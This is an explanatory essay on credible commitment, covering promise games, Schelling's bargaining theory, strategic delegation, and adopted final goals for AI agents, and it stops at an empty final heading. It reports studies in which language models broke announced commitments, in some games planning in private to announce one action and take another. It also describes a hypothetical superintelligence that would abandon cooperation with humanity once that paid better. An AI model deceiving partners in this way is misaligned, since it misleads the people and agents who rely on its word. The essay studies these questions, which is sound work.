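# Credible commitment through adopted goals: how agents can enforce bargains by changing what they want and letting others check it

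## Why promises fail and how a goal could make them believable

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out. Economists and game theorists study such commitments because many bargains require one party to act first and trust the other to act later. That trust is risky when the other party would gain by breaking its word. People have long dealt with this problem through courts, reputations and physical safeguards. Another remedy is for the agent to adopt honouring its commitments as a goal in itself and let others check that it has this goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this approach in 2012 when discussing artificial agents that can change their own goals. Economists studying delegation and the evolution of preferences, and philosophers studying promises, had already developed much of the same reasoning.

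### The promise game

A game with two players and two decisions shows the difficulty. Suppose one player, the promisor, promises to build a machine next month if the other, the partner, pays for it now. The partner first decides whether to rely on the promise and pay. If it doesn't pay, there is no deal. If it pays, the promisor can build the machine or keep the money and build nothing.

| Outcome | Promisor gets | Partner gets |
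|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 | 1 |
| Partner relies, promisor keeps its word | 3 | 3 |
| Partner relies, promisor breaks its word | 5 | 0 |

The figures come from each player's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome based on how much the player wants it. They cover everything the player cares about, so if the promisor would feel some guilt over cheating, the 5 is the value after subtracting that guilt.

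Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back to the first. The promisor decides last. By then it has the money, and it gets 3 if it builds and 5 if it doesn't, so it does not build. The partner can predict this, so it refuses to pay, which leaves it with 1 instead of 0. Both players end up with 1, though both would have preferred 3 each. Being free to cheat therefore leaves the promisor 2 worse off. Its assurances can't persuade the partner, because a promisor that intended to cheat would offer the same ones.

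This reasoning relies on the rule that a plan counts only if the agent would still want to follow it when the time came. Nash equilibrium, the older standard in game theory, requires only that each player's strategy be a best reply to the other's. This standard allows some outcomes that rest on threats or promises nobody would carry out, according to *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Nobel Prize's background paper for that year's economics award. In 1965, Reinhard Selten ruled out many of these outcomes with a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires best replies in every part of the game, including the parts that play never reaches. In the promise game, both standards lead to no deal, since the promisor's best reply to payment is to keep the money.

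### Gaining by giving up a choice

The promisor would do better with fewer options. If it could make cheating impossible, and the partner knew this, the partner would pay and the promisor would end with 3. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the classic treatment of this paradox, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

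His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than he would give for the house. His claim has become true, and he need only show the seller the bet. (The seller does have an answer, which is to find the third party and pay for the buyer's release.)

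Unlike the buyer, who binds himself against the seller's interest, a promisor binds itself in the partner's favour. Schelling thought the power to do so valuable enough to count as a privilege. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal rights, and a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Schelling also sketched a game in which either party can cheat the other. If they act in turn, one must be able to bind itself so that the other can safely go first. If they act at the same time, both must be able to bind themselves. In the machine deal, only the promisor can cheat, so only the promisor needs to be bound.

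A court can make a promise believable by making breach expensive. Suppose it would order a defaulting promisor to pay the partner damages of 3. Breach would then leave the promisor with 2, less than the 3 it gets by building the machine, so the partner could safely pay. This requires that courts be willing to enforce the agreement, that the promisor own enough to pay the damages, and that someone be able to establish whether it performed. Schelling gives examples where one of these conditions fails: firms whose price agreements courts will not enforce, a contractor with no assets where the law does not imprison debtors, and a citizen who sells his vote under a secret ballot. Because the vote-buyer can see only the election result, he may have to make payment depend on whether his candidate wins rather than on how the citizen voted.

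Reputation works only if others learn both what the promisor promised and what it did, and if the promisor would lose more in the future than it gains by cheating now. Suppose the two parties in the promise game expect to play repeatedly, and the partner refuses every deal after a single breach. If the promisor cheats, it gets 5 instead of 3 today, but 1 instead of 3 in each later round. It gains 2 once and loses 2 in every round after that. If it values later rounds as much as the present one, it does better to keep its word as long as it always expects, on average, more than one further round. This no longer holds if the parties know which round is the last. The last round is the same as the one-off game, so the promisor cheats. Keeping its word in the round before would therefore bring no later benefit, so it cheats there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

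When two parties have no future dealings to keep them honest, Schelling suggests creating some by dividing the bargain into stages. For example, two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did can give in small instalments, so that neither ever has more than one instalment at risk. They still have no later exchange to keep them honest on the final instalment, but much less is at stake.

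Physical devices make it impossible to break a promise. A general who burns the bridges behind his troops cannot retreat. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use can make it useless. The Nobel Prize paper stresses that such moves work only if they are irreversible or very hard to undo, and if the other side knows about them. The larger limitation is that most promises offer nothing suitable to destroy. The machine-builder, for example, has nothing it could destroy that would leave it able to build the machine but unable to do anything else. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves.

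In Schelling's bleakest case, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him. But once free, the prisoner will have good reason to talk. No court will enforce the promise, and the two will never deal with each other again. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of his captor.

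### Changing what the agent wants

A prisoner would not need to hand over blackmail material if he could turn himself into someone who never breaks his word and show the kidnapper that he had done so. People cannot ordinarily do this at will. Schelling came close to the idea when he remarked that a person making a threat might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the harm to himself, but he thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful." An artificial agent that could edit its own goals might also have this option.

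The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro raised this possibility while arguing that AI systems will usually avoid changing their goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and represent their goals as utility functions. They will also protect those functions, because a system that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, describes exceptions. Omohundro treated two as curiosities: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, and one so large that storing it becomes a burden. He was more interested in an exception he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may add a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves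 it worse off, and then reveal the new function to its opponent, who now has a reason to hold back. This is a threat, and threats bring problems of their own, but the same method can support a promise.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separates final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. Like Omohundro, he holds that agents generally have reason to prevent changes to their final goals, a tendency he calls goal-content integrity. But he also lists situations in which an agent may change them on purpose. In one, which he calls social signalling, an agent misses out on good deals because potential partners cannot trust it to deliver its side. Such an agent might wish to "adopt as a final goal the honoring of its earlier commitments" and to let others verify that it has done so. Agents able to modify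 their goals flexibly and transparently could therefore enforce deals among themselves.

Bostrom's proposal takes up only three sentences and a footnote citing Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), which examines when a powerful AI would do better by cooperating than by attacking. Bostrom does not model the new goal, say how much weight the agent must give it, or explain how anyone would verify it.

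His exception follows from the same calculation as the rule. An agent can judge a new final goal only by the goals it already has. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a machine that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It asks which goal will lead to more paperclips, and the answer is usually the old one. In the promise game, however, the promisor can serve its old goal better by taking on a new one. Its original goal is the final goal it starts with, and its adopted goal is a new final goal of honouring commitments. With only the original goal, the promisor ends with 1. If it visibly takes on the adopted goal as well, and that goal is strong enough to make it keep its promise, it ends with 3, measured by its original goal.

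Resolving to build the machine is not enough if the promisor keeps its original goal. The resolution would have to hold after the partner had paid, when keeping the money would serve that goal better, and the partner can foresee this. Adopting a new goal benefits the promisor only because of how the partner responds to it.

Miller and colleagues name three conditions that they think account for most cases in which an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would want to change its utility function:

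1. It expects to do better, by the measure of its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

In their view, a rational agent should change its goals if and only if it expects to be better off, judged by its current goals. The other conditions help explain where that gain could come from. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would not need anyone's trust, and they expect it would keep its original goals.

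Observation matters just as much in the promise game, because a partner that cannot see the promisor's goals cannot base its decision on them. A wary partner refuses, and the promisor gets 1 whether or not it has changed its goals. A trusting partner pays either way, and a promisor that has changed its goals gets 3 instead of 5. So an unseen change never helps the promisor, judged by its original goal, and sometimes hurts it. Miller and colleagues also quote Omohundro's warning that the opponent has to believe what the agent reveals, which he conceded adds further complexities.

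Miller and colleagues derive the three conditions by argument and allow for exceptions, such as an agent that values changing its goals for its own sake. They also note that reputation restrains an agent less if it can rewrite its goals, because after publicly breaking its word it can win back future partners by adopting the goal. Others will then rely less on its fear of losing its good name. An agent known to be capable of the change may also look suspicious if it declines to make it. Miller and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who everyone knows could have cast a truth-telling spell on himself before a business negotiation but chose not to.

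### Why the goal has to be final

An agent can have strong instrumental reasons for keeping its word, such as fear of the court or hope of another contract. These reasons disappear when it would gain from breaking its word and nobody would punish it. In his conclusion, Bostrom gives the extreme example of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The machine promotes human welfare because that happens to be the best way to get more decimals. If destroying humanity would later yield more decimals than cooperating, the machine would change its conduct at once, even though its goal had stayed the same.

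Suppose two machine-builders are in their last month of business, with no court to fear and no later customers. Keeping the money without building the machine is worth 5, and building it is worth 3. A builder that valued its word only as a means keeps the money. A builder that has adopted honouring commitments as a final goal also counts the breach itself as a loss, so it subtracts a breach penalty from the 5. If the penalty is more than 2, it builds the machine.

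This goal can count as final even though the agent adopted it to get better deals, because an agent's reason for acquiring a goal need not be its reason for acting on it afterwards. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child expecting to value the child for its own sake, though they do not particularly value it that way when they decide. Once they have the child, they do not look after it as a means to their earlier ends. The promisor must treat its adopted goal in the same way. If it asked before each performance whether having the goal still served its original ends, it would find in the last month that it did not, and the partner would again be dealing with the promisor of the original game.

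Both builders behave alike as long as courts and customers keep them honest, so a partner who studies their records will find no difference between them. They behave differently only when that outside pressure is gone, and by then the partner has paid. To tell them apart beforehand, the partner needs evidence about their goals that their records can't provide.

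## How an adopted goal changes what an agent will do

Suppose the promisor in the machine deal has visibly adopted the goal of honouring its commitments, with a breach penalty of d. It still wants everything it wanted before, except that it now puts a lower value on breaking its word.

| Outcome | Promisor, by its original goal | Promisor, with the adopted goal | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
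| Partner relies, promisor keeps its word | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Partner relies, promisor breaks its word | 5 | 5 − d | 0 |

Once the partner has paid, the promisor gets 3 from building the machine and 5 − d from breaching, where d is the penalty, so it prefers to build only if d is more than 2. A penalty of exactly 2 leaves it indifferent, so the partner can't count on it. With a penalty of 3, the promisor gets only 2 from breaching, so it builds. The partner can work this out, so it pays and ends with 3 instead of 1.

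The same condition holds for any promise. If keeping it is worth K to the promisor and breaking it is worth B, the penalty must exceed B − K, the gain from breach. The size of the deal doesn't matter, so a promisor who gets 1,003 by keeping a promise and 1,005 by breaking it also needs a penalty above 2.

A promisor with a penalty of 3 ends with 3 instead of 1, judged by its original goal. It never breaks its word, so it never incurs the penalty, and in this game a penalty of 3,000 would leave it with the same 3. A penalty of 1 would achieve nothing, because breach would still be worth 4, more than the 3 from keeping its word, and the partner would still refuse.

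The size of a penalty matters only relative to the other numbers in the same utility function. If the promisor multiplied all the other numbers by ten and left the penalty at 3, it would still rank the three outcomes the same way by its original goal. But the gain from breach would rise from 2 to 20, which exceeds the penalty, so it would keep the money. The partner therefore needs to know how much the promisor wants other things, as well as how much it minds breaking its word.

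### When breach would go unnoticed, or nothing comes after

If a court always detects a breach, damages of 3 give the promisor the same reason to perform as a breach penalty of 3. If the court detects a breach with probability q, the promisor expects to lose only 3q by cheating, which is enough to deter it only when q is more than two-thirds. The breach penalty applies in full even if nobody else finds out, because the promisor applies it to its own conduct and knows what it did.

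Reputation depends on discovery and also on the future. In the repeated version of the machine deal, a promisor that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round once its partner has found out. Let n be the number of further rounds it expects, and let q be the chance that the partner discovers the breach. A promisor that values later rounds as much as the present one then keeps its word if

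d + 2qn > 2.

With no adopted goal, d is 0, and only reputation gives the promisor a reason to keep the bargain. Four further rounds with certain discovery are more than enough, since 2qn is then 8. But if the chance of discovery is only one in ten, 2qn falls to 0.8, and the promisor needs a breach penalty of more than 1.2 to make up the difference. In a single encounter, n is 0, so the penalty must exceed 2 whatever the chance of discovery.

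A small penalty can therefore supplement a reputation, but only while it is uncertain when the relationship will end. If both sides know which round is the last, a promisor with a penalty of 1 will cheat in it, and cooperation unravels backward from that round, as it did without any penalty. A penalty above 2 prevents this because the promisor would keep its word even in the last round.

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's survey of ways for advanced AI systems to bind themselves, gives the example of lending an expensive camera. Lending it to a sibling seems less risky than lending it to a stranger, because siblings will probably deal with each other often. This assurance depends on the two parties' circumstances. Leskelä looks instead for a mechanism that would support a wide range of commitments, and doubts that any candidate clearly does. An adopted goal would have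 the right form, since its penalty for breaking a deal would be the same even in a single deal with a stranger, but the stranger would still have to find out that the penalty exists.

### How large the penalty should be

A promisor with a fixed penalty of 10 will break a promise whenever it would gain more than 10 from doing so. If keeping the money would bring it 50 more than building the machine, it still gains 40 by breaking the promise, even after the penalty. A partner who knows the penalty can trust the promisor with small deals but should refuse this one.

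The promisor could instead adopt a penalty that grows with the stakes, for example twice the partner's loss from the breach, or an absolute rule never to break a commitment. To compare the three, suppose both parties care only about money, so that one's gain and the other's loss are measured in the same unit.

| Promisor's gain from breach | Partner's loss from breach | Fixed penalty of 10 | Penalty of twice the partner's loss | Absolute rule |
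|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| 8 | 1 | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| 50 | 60 | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| 50 | 3 | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |

The fixed penalty makes the promisor give up 8 to spare the partner a loss of 1, yet lets it break its promise when the partner would lose 60. The parties can partly fix this by using Schelling's method of dividing a deal into instalments. If the promisor would gain 50 by breaking the deal, they can split it into ten promises, so that breaking each one gains only 5. The promisor then faces a penalty of 10 for each promise it breaks, or 100 for all ten.

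Scaling the penalty to the partner's loss avoids these mistakes, but somebody has to measure the loss, and the partner has a reason to exaggerate it. The parties could instead fix the amount in the promise. The partner also remains unprotected when the promisor's gain is much larger than the partner's loss, as in the last row. The promisor could then compensate the partner for the loss of 3 and still be far ahead, but the goal described here doesn't require it to.

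An absolute rule protects the partner in all four cases, but it is harder to express as a penalty. If breach is infinitely bad, so is any chance of breach, and the promisor would use everything it has to cut the risk of late delivery from one in a million to one in two million. An agent that also wants other things would need a rule that forbids deliberate breach without giving unlimited weight to accidents.

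Judged by its original goal, the promisor does better with a weaker penalty than the partner would like. Suppose breach has a nine-in-ten chance of bringing the usual gain of 2 and a one-in-ten chance of bringing 50, and the promisor learns which only after the partner has paid. Under an absolute rule against breach, the promisor always builds the machine and gets 3. With a fixed penalty of 10, it builds nine times out of ten and otherwise breaks its word and gets 53, for an average of 8 by its original goal. The partner expects 2.7, which still beats the 1 it gets by refusing. The partner does better to pay as long as the chance of performance is above one in three. A promisor that can choose its own penalty will therefore look for the weakest one its partners will accept. They may in turn offer a lower price to a promisor whose penalty is known to be limited.

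### Acting through someone with different goals

Few people can rewrite their own goals, but many can appoint someone with different goals to change how others respond. Economists call this strategic delegation. Schelling pointed to criminals who use thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, and to governments that publicly hand authority to a commander whose motives everyone knows. In both cases, the delegate will carry out a response that others might have expected the person in charge to avoid.

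John Vickers gave the idea a formal treatment in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and other economists soon built on it. A small example with two firms shows how it works. They sell the same product, have no costs, and each decide how much to make. The price is 12 minus their total output. If both pursue profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now one owner hires a manager who values profit plus an extra 3 for every unit sold. This manager will make more than a profit-seeker would against any given output by the rival. The rival knows this and cuts back. The firm with the manager ends up making 6 units, its rival makes 3, and the price is 3. The owner earns 18, up from 16, by putting someone in charge who isn't trying to maximise the owner's profit. (If both owners do this, both can end up worse off.)

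Delegation can also support cooperation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which every player can hire an agent to play for it and the agents' contracts are common knowledge. This means that everyone knows the terms, knows that the others know them, and so on. They reported that every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

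In the machine deal, a simple contract is enough. The promisor puts a manager in charge and promises him a fee of 0.5 if he delivers the machine and nothing if he doesn't. The manager will deliver, and the partner can see this from the contract, so the promisor ends with 2.5 after the fee instead of 1. The same game shows that the theorem can apply only to outcomes that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. The outcome in which the promisor gets 5 and the partner gets 0 is also Pareto-optimal, since any change would leave the promisor with less. But no contract could bring it about, because a partner who understands the game would refuse and secure 1.

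Cooperation is harder to arrange when both sides can cheat. The two firms would together earn the most by making 3 units each, earning 18 each. An owner could make 3 units the manager's best reply to a rival making 3 by docking the manager 3 for every unit sold. But if only one owner does this and the other still pursues profit, the restrained firm earns 10 and its rival earns 25, so each owner's restraint has to depend on the other's.

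*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies one way to create that dependence, also in a market with two firms. The owners can see each other's contracts and renegotiate them before the managers start to compete. They can then coordinate on any market outcome that gives them at least what they would earn from ordinary strategic delegation, including the one with the highest joint profit. If they fail to coordinate, they fall back on ordinary delegation. In the example above, that would leave each firm with about 11.5, so an owner who would otherwise have undercut the other has a good deal to lose. Customers pay higher prices when the owners cooperate in this way.

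Hiring a manager differs from adopting a goal in where the motive to deliver comes from. The machine-builder's manager delivers because the machine-builder pays him to, and the machine-builder still has the original goal. Once the partner has paid, the machine-builder can offer the manager 1 to keep the money instead of delivering. The manager prefers 1 to 0.5, and the machine-builder gets 4 instead of 2.5. A partner who has read the contract must therefore also be sure that no such side deal will follow. An agent that has changed its own goals has no employer who could make that offer. It still wants the 5, but it weighs the 5 against its own breach penalty in a single decision and chooses to build.

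Delegation also costs the promisor a fee in every deal, whereas it incurs the breach penalty only if it breaks its word. And the manager will work for the fee only if he believes that the promisor will pay it, so the arrangement depends on another promise, which a court may have to enforce. Schelling's commander is closer to an agent with an adopted goal, because the government chose him for motives he already had, but it can still dismiss him. Delegation does have a practical advantage that a modified mind may lack, because the partner can ask to see the delegate's contract.

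### Whether people value keeping their word

The breach penalty would be more plausible if people already had something like it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews many experiments on social dilemmas, in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all are better off if nobody does. Letting participants talk beforehand sharply reduces selfish play, largely because they make commitments and keep them.

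Economists disagree about why people keep promises. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg argued in 2006 that people don't want to disappoint someone whose expectations they have raised. Christoph Vanberg argued in 2008 that people care about the promise itself. The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour, since a promise normally raises expectations, but their predictions differ when people deal with someone they made no promise to who expects just as much.

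This difference affects which goal an agent should adopt. Suppose the promisor in the machine deal minds disappointing its partner, and its penalty for doing so is proportional to how likely the partner thought it was to get the machine: 4 if the partner was certain, 2 if it thought the chance was one-half. The promisor will keep its word only if the partner put the chance above one-half. But the partner does better to pay whenever it puts the chance above one-third. A partner whose confidence lies between the two will pay and get nothing, because its doubts make the penalty too small to deter cheating. A promisor that values keeping its promise for its own sake would face the same penalty whatever the partner expected.

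Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment with 234 people, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma either with each other or with the AI model GPT-5.2. In each round, each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Against the AI, people cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate and in 84% when they could chat before the first round.

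The researchers then compared messages with later choices. Players who had said they would cooperate if the other player did followed through in 94% to 98% of cases. When the other player defected, those who had threatened to punish defection did so only 50% of the time. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2 in the games against the AI. According to the paper's breakdown by speaker, people made only about one in twenty of the conditional offers before play, and even fewer between rounds. The high rate of promise-keeping therefore mostly reflects GPT-5.2's behavior.

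Players also had reason to keep these promises without a breach penalty. A player who defected gained 7 at once, but if the other player then stopped cooperating, the defector lost 13 in each later round, and there were four of those on average. Even someone who puts no value on a promise has little reason to risk 52 to gain 7. An experiment can detect a preference for keeping one's word only if players would gain overall by breaking it.

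People may also apply such a preference selectively. Anwar and Georgalos cite research showing that, in single games without communication, people expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one but cooperate with it less and feel less guilty about exploiting it.

### Whether language models keep their word when breaking it pays

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six games, each played only once so that reputation could not affect the choice. They told the model the rules, the action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense, and 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group.

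The 56.6% figure does not measure dishonesty, because the researchers tested every possible announcement, including ones that no sensible player would have made. If every announcement came up equally often, a model that ignored its announcement and always chose the same action would depart from half of them in the three games with two actions and from five-sixths in the three games with six actions, or about two-thirds on average. The models' rate was somewhat lower, perhaps because their announcements influenced their choices a little or because the announced action was sometimes the best one anyway.

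The set-up also favoured breach. The models hadn't chosen the announcements they were supposed to honour, and the rules told them that their goal was to maximise their final payout. An agent that follows this instruction literally has a breach penalty of zero. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Another model, GPT-5.1, reviewed the explanations for 20,428 departures, and most showed little or no recognition that the model was going back on its announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing the payoff without reflecting on the promise, though they note that written reasoning may leave things out.

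The board game Diplomacy gives models more room to make promises of their own. Seven players each control a great power of Europe, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) followed four models through eight games each and used GPT-4o to identify promises and judge whether the next moves fulfilled them. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

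The models broke between 10% and 30% of their promises to stay neutral, and between 60% and 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units. A small fixed penalty for breaking promises would produce roughly this pattern, since a player often gives up little by staying neutral and can give up a lot by lending an army. But a player with no penalty would show a similar pattern. Some of the breaches may also have been mistakes, because the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models often gave invalid orders in the same study's benchmark games.

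In a second study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, a model first made a private plan, then announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. When all five players were copies of one model, the share of announcements broken depended heavily on the game:

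| Model | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In the games where models broke their announcements most often, they had planned more than 90% of the breaches, writing in their private plans that they would announce one thing and do another.

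The payoffs help explain the spread. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives the person who orders it 5 more in enjoyment than a cheap one and adds 6 to the bill, but that person pays only a fifth of the increase. Breaking a promise to order the cheap dish therefore always gains a player 3.8, and only a breach penalty larger than that would prevent it. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. If all the players announce the same effort and the others deliver it, a player who does less loses more in reward than it saves in effort. Claude, which had a perfect record there, kept its word when doing so was in its interest. GPT-5.2 kept nearly all its offers to cooperate in the repeated game with people, where it could expect to lose by defecting, and broke nearly all its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma.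 The two experiments differ in other ways too, but neither gives any sign of a breach penalty large enough to outweigh a real gain from breaking a promise.

The rate at which models break their announcements can mislead, because it doesn't show what they announced. Groups of Llama models broke 98.4% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left all of them better off. In groups that combined Claude and GPT-5.2, both models started by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about nine times out of ten. By the fourth round they always ordered what they announced, but only because they now announced the expensive dish. The trust scores they gave each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but they still earned 2 per round, when they could have earned 3 if they had all ordered the cheap dish.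 A player will keep an announcement to do what suits it best without the threat of a penalty, but such an announcement doesn't help anyone reach a better deal.

Llama did badly when it played with the other models, because it tended to treat their announcements as commitments. When they announced the cheap dish, it ordered the cheap dish, but they ordered the expensive one. A single Llama among four GPT-5.2 players earned an average of 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude players, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The gap did not close over ten rounds, even though Llama saw the others go back on their announcements. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else's promises.

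## What the goal must say

If an agent's goal required only that it keep its promises, it could satisfy the goal by promising only what it already planned to do, as Claude and GPT-5.2 came to do in the Diner's Dilemma. Its partner therefore needs to know what counts as a breach under the goal, as well as how large the penalty is.

### Three possible wordings

Suppose the machine-builder can find every course of action its goal allows and always takes the best one. We can then deduce what it would do under different wordings of the goal, but these deductions are not experimental findings.

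If the builder's goal is to keep as many promises as possible, it will repeatedly promise the partner trivial things, such as that it will blink. These promises are easy to keep but worthless, and they can crowd out the ones that matter. If building the machine takes a month, and the builder could keep a thousand trivial promises in that time, it will break its promise to build the machine. Weighting each promise by its value to the partner would help, but the builder would then look for valuable things to promise that it was going to do anyway, such as not burning down the partner's house.

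A builder whose goal is to break as few promises as possible can best achieve it by making none. If it also keeps its original goal, it will still make some promises, but it will turn down good deals that carry a small risk of breach. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a supplier fails and the machine never arrives, and the penalty for a breach is 50 whatever the cause. The expected penalty is 2.5, so the deal is worth 0.5 to the builder instead of 3, and it prefers no deal, which is worth 1. Once it has made a promise, it has a reason to seek a release, which would leave it with 5 instead of 3. It would give up as much as 2 to get one, perhaps by warning the partner of endless delays. It would also break one promise today to avoid breaking two next year, so the partner would have to worry about the builder's promises to everyone else.

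A rule never to choose a breach avoids that last problem. Robert Nozick drew the same contrast for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), between trying to minimise violations of rights and treating rights as "side constraints" that a person may not violate even to prevent other violations. A builder with this rule rejects every option that would be a breach and picks the best of the rest by its original goal. It gains nothing from making trivial promises, and a supplier's failure is not a breach that it chose.

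The rule still has loopholes. The builder could take the money and sell its tools. By the due date it would be unable to build the machine, so it would not be choosing to breach. It could also hire an assistant whom it expects to fail. The rule therefore has to apply from the moment of the promise. The builder must do nothing that it expects to prevent performance, and it must take reasonable care to perform. The rule also leaves the builder free to press for a release from the promise, so the goal must specify which releases count.

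### Which promises count

A goal of keeping every promise would help Schelling's kidnapped prisoner, who needs his captor to believe that he will keep quiet once he is free. It would also give people more reason to kidnap him, since they could rely on any promise they frightened him into making. The law generally lets people out of contracts they made under threat. An agent whose goal visibly makes the same exception gives others less reason to threaten it, much as visible resistance to blackmail would. But if someone kidnaps it anyway, it can't secure its release with a promise.

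The exclusion should depend on who caused the danger, not just on how desperate the promisor was. A stranded sailor who promises a passing captain a reasonable fee for rescue is desperate too, but the captain did not strand him. If promises made in desperation never counted, the captain could not rely on being paid.

The goal should have a similar exclusion for deception. If the partner lies about what the machine is for, the builder shouldn't have to deliver it. This doesn't hurt an honest partner as long as the builder can't falsely claim that the partner lied. Mistakes are harder because the promisor makes many of them itself. Suppose the builder forgets the cost of steel and quotes too low a price. If its own errors excused it from delivering, it could quote carelessly, take the money, and then look for errors. A narrower exclusion would cover only mistakes that the partner shared or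 knew about, such as when both wrongly believed that someone makes a particular part.

Promises can also conflict. If the builder sells the same machine to two buyers, it will break a promise whatever it does, so a rule against ever choosing a breach leaves it with no permitted option. The goal can discourage such double sales by treating the second sale as a breach of the first promise. But a fire might destroy one of two machines that the builder had honestly promised to different buyers. The goal must then rank the promises, perhaps putting the earlier one first, and require the builder to compensate the buyer who gets no machine.

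Every exclusion makes the promise less reliable, though the partner can tolerate some. The machine deal, for example, would still be worth making if an excuse arose one time in ten. But the partner can't tolerate an excuse that the promisor can create or declare whenever it would rather keep the money.

### What the promise leaves out

Any list of exclusions will miss some events because nobody thought of them. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what each party must do in every circumstance. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing down all that they do foresee takes time and money. They may also leave out terms, such as a promise to do one's best, that depend on facts a court couldn't establish even if both parties knew them. An adopted goal helps with these terms because it doesn't rely on a court, but it can't supply terms that nobody thought to write.

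Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that ownership matters because the owner decides how to use an asset wherever the contract leaves such a gap. In the machine deal, this favours the builder, who owns the workshop. Suppose the agreement doesn't mention transport. Once the partner has paid, the builder asks for an extra sum, worth 2 to each of them, to bring the machine to the partner's site. The partner agrees, because that leaves it with 1 instead of 0. The builder ends with 5, as much as it would have gained by cheating, without breaking the agreement. A partner that foresees this does no better by dealing than by refusing. Economists call this problem hold-up.

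The goal therefore needs to specify who interprets the agreement where it has gaps. If the builder does, it will prefer readings under which it has not breached, because it still wants the 5. The breach penalty can't prevent this, since it applies only to what the builder counts as a breach. If the partner does, it can claim that the agreement included extras such as gold plating.

The parties could name an arbiter, who would only have to interpret the promise because the builder's goal would make it obey the ruling. Someone would still have to find an impartial arbiter and give it the facts. Or the goal could require the builder to do what both parties would have agreed to if they had thought of the problem at the start. This requires no third party, but the builder must want the true answer rather than the most convenient one. Resolving doubtful cases in the partner's favour, up to some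 limit on how much the builder gives up, would leave less room for self-serving readings.

The partner should usually be able to release the builder from the duty. Suppose the partner cancels its project and has no more use for the machine. If the builder builds it anyway, the builder gets 3 and the partner gets 0. If the builder instead pays the partner 1 to be released, the builder gets 4 and the partner gets 1. Both would lose this gain if the builder's goal required it to build the machine even after being released.

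The builder could also use renegotiation to pressure the partner, for example by offering to deliver on time only if the partner accepted a cheaper machine. To prevent this, the goal can apply the same tests to a release as to a promise, so that a release doesn't count if the builder obtained it by threats, lies or hiding facts that the partner needed. Threatening to do less than it promised would count as such a threat. The builder could still ask openly for a release and pay for it.

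### Whether to keep unfair bargains

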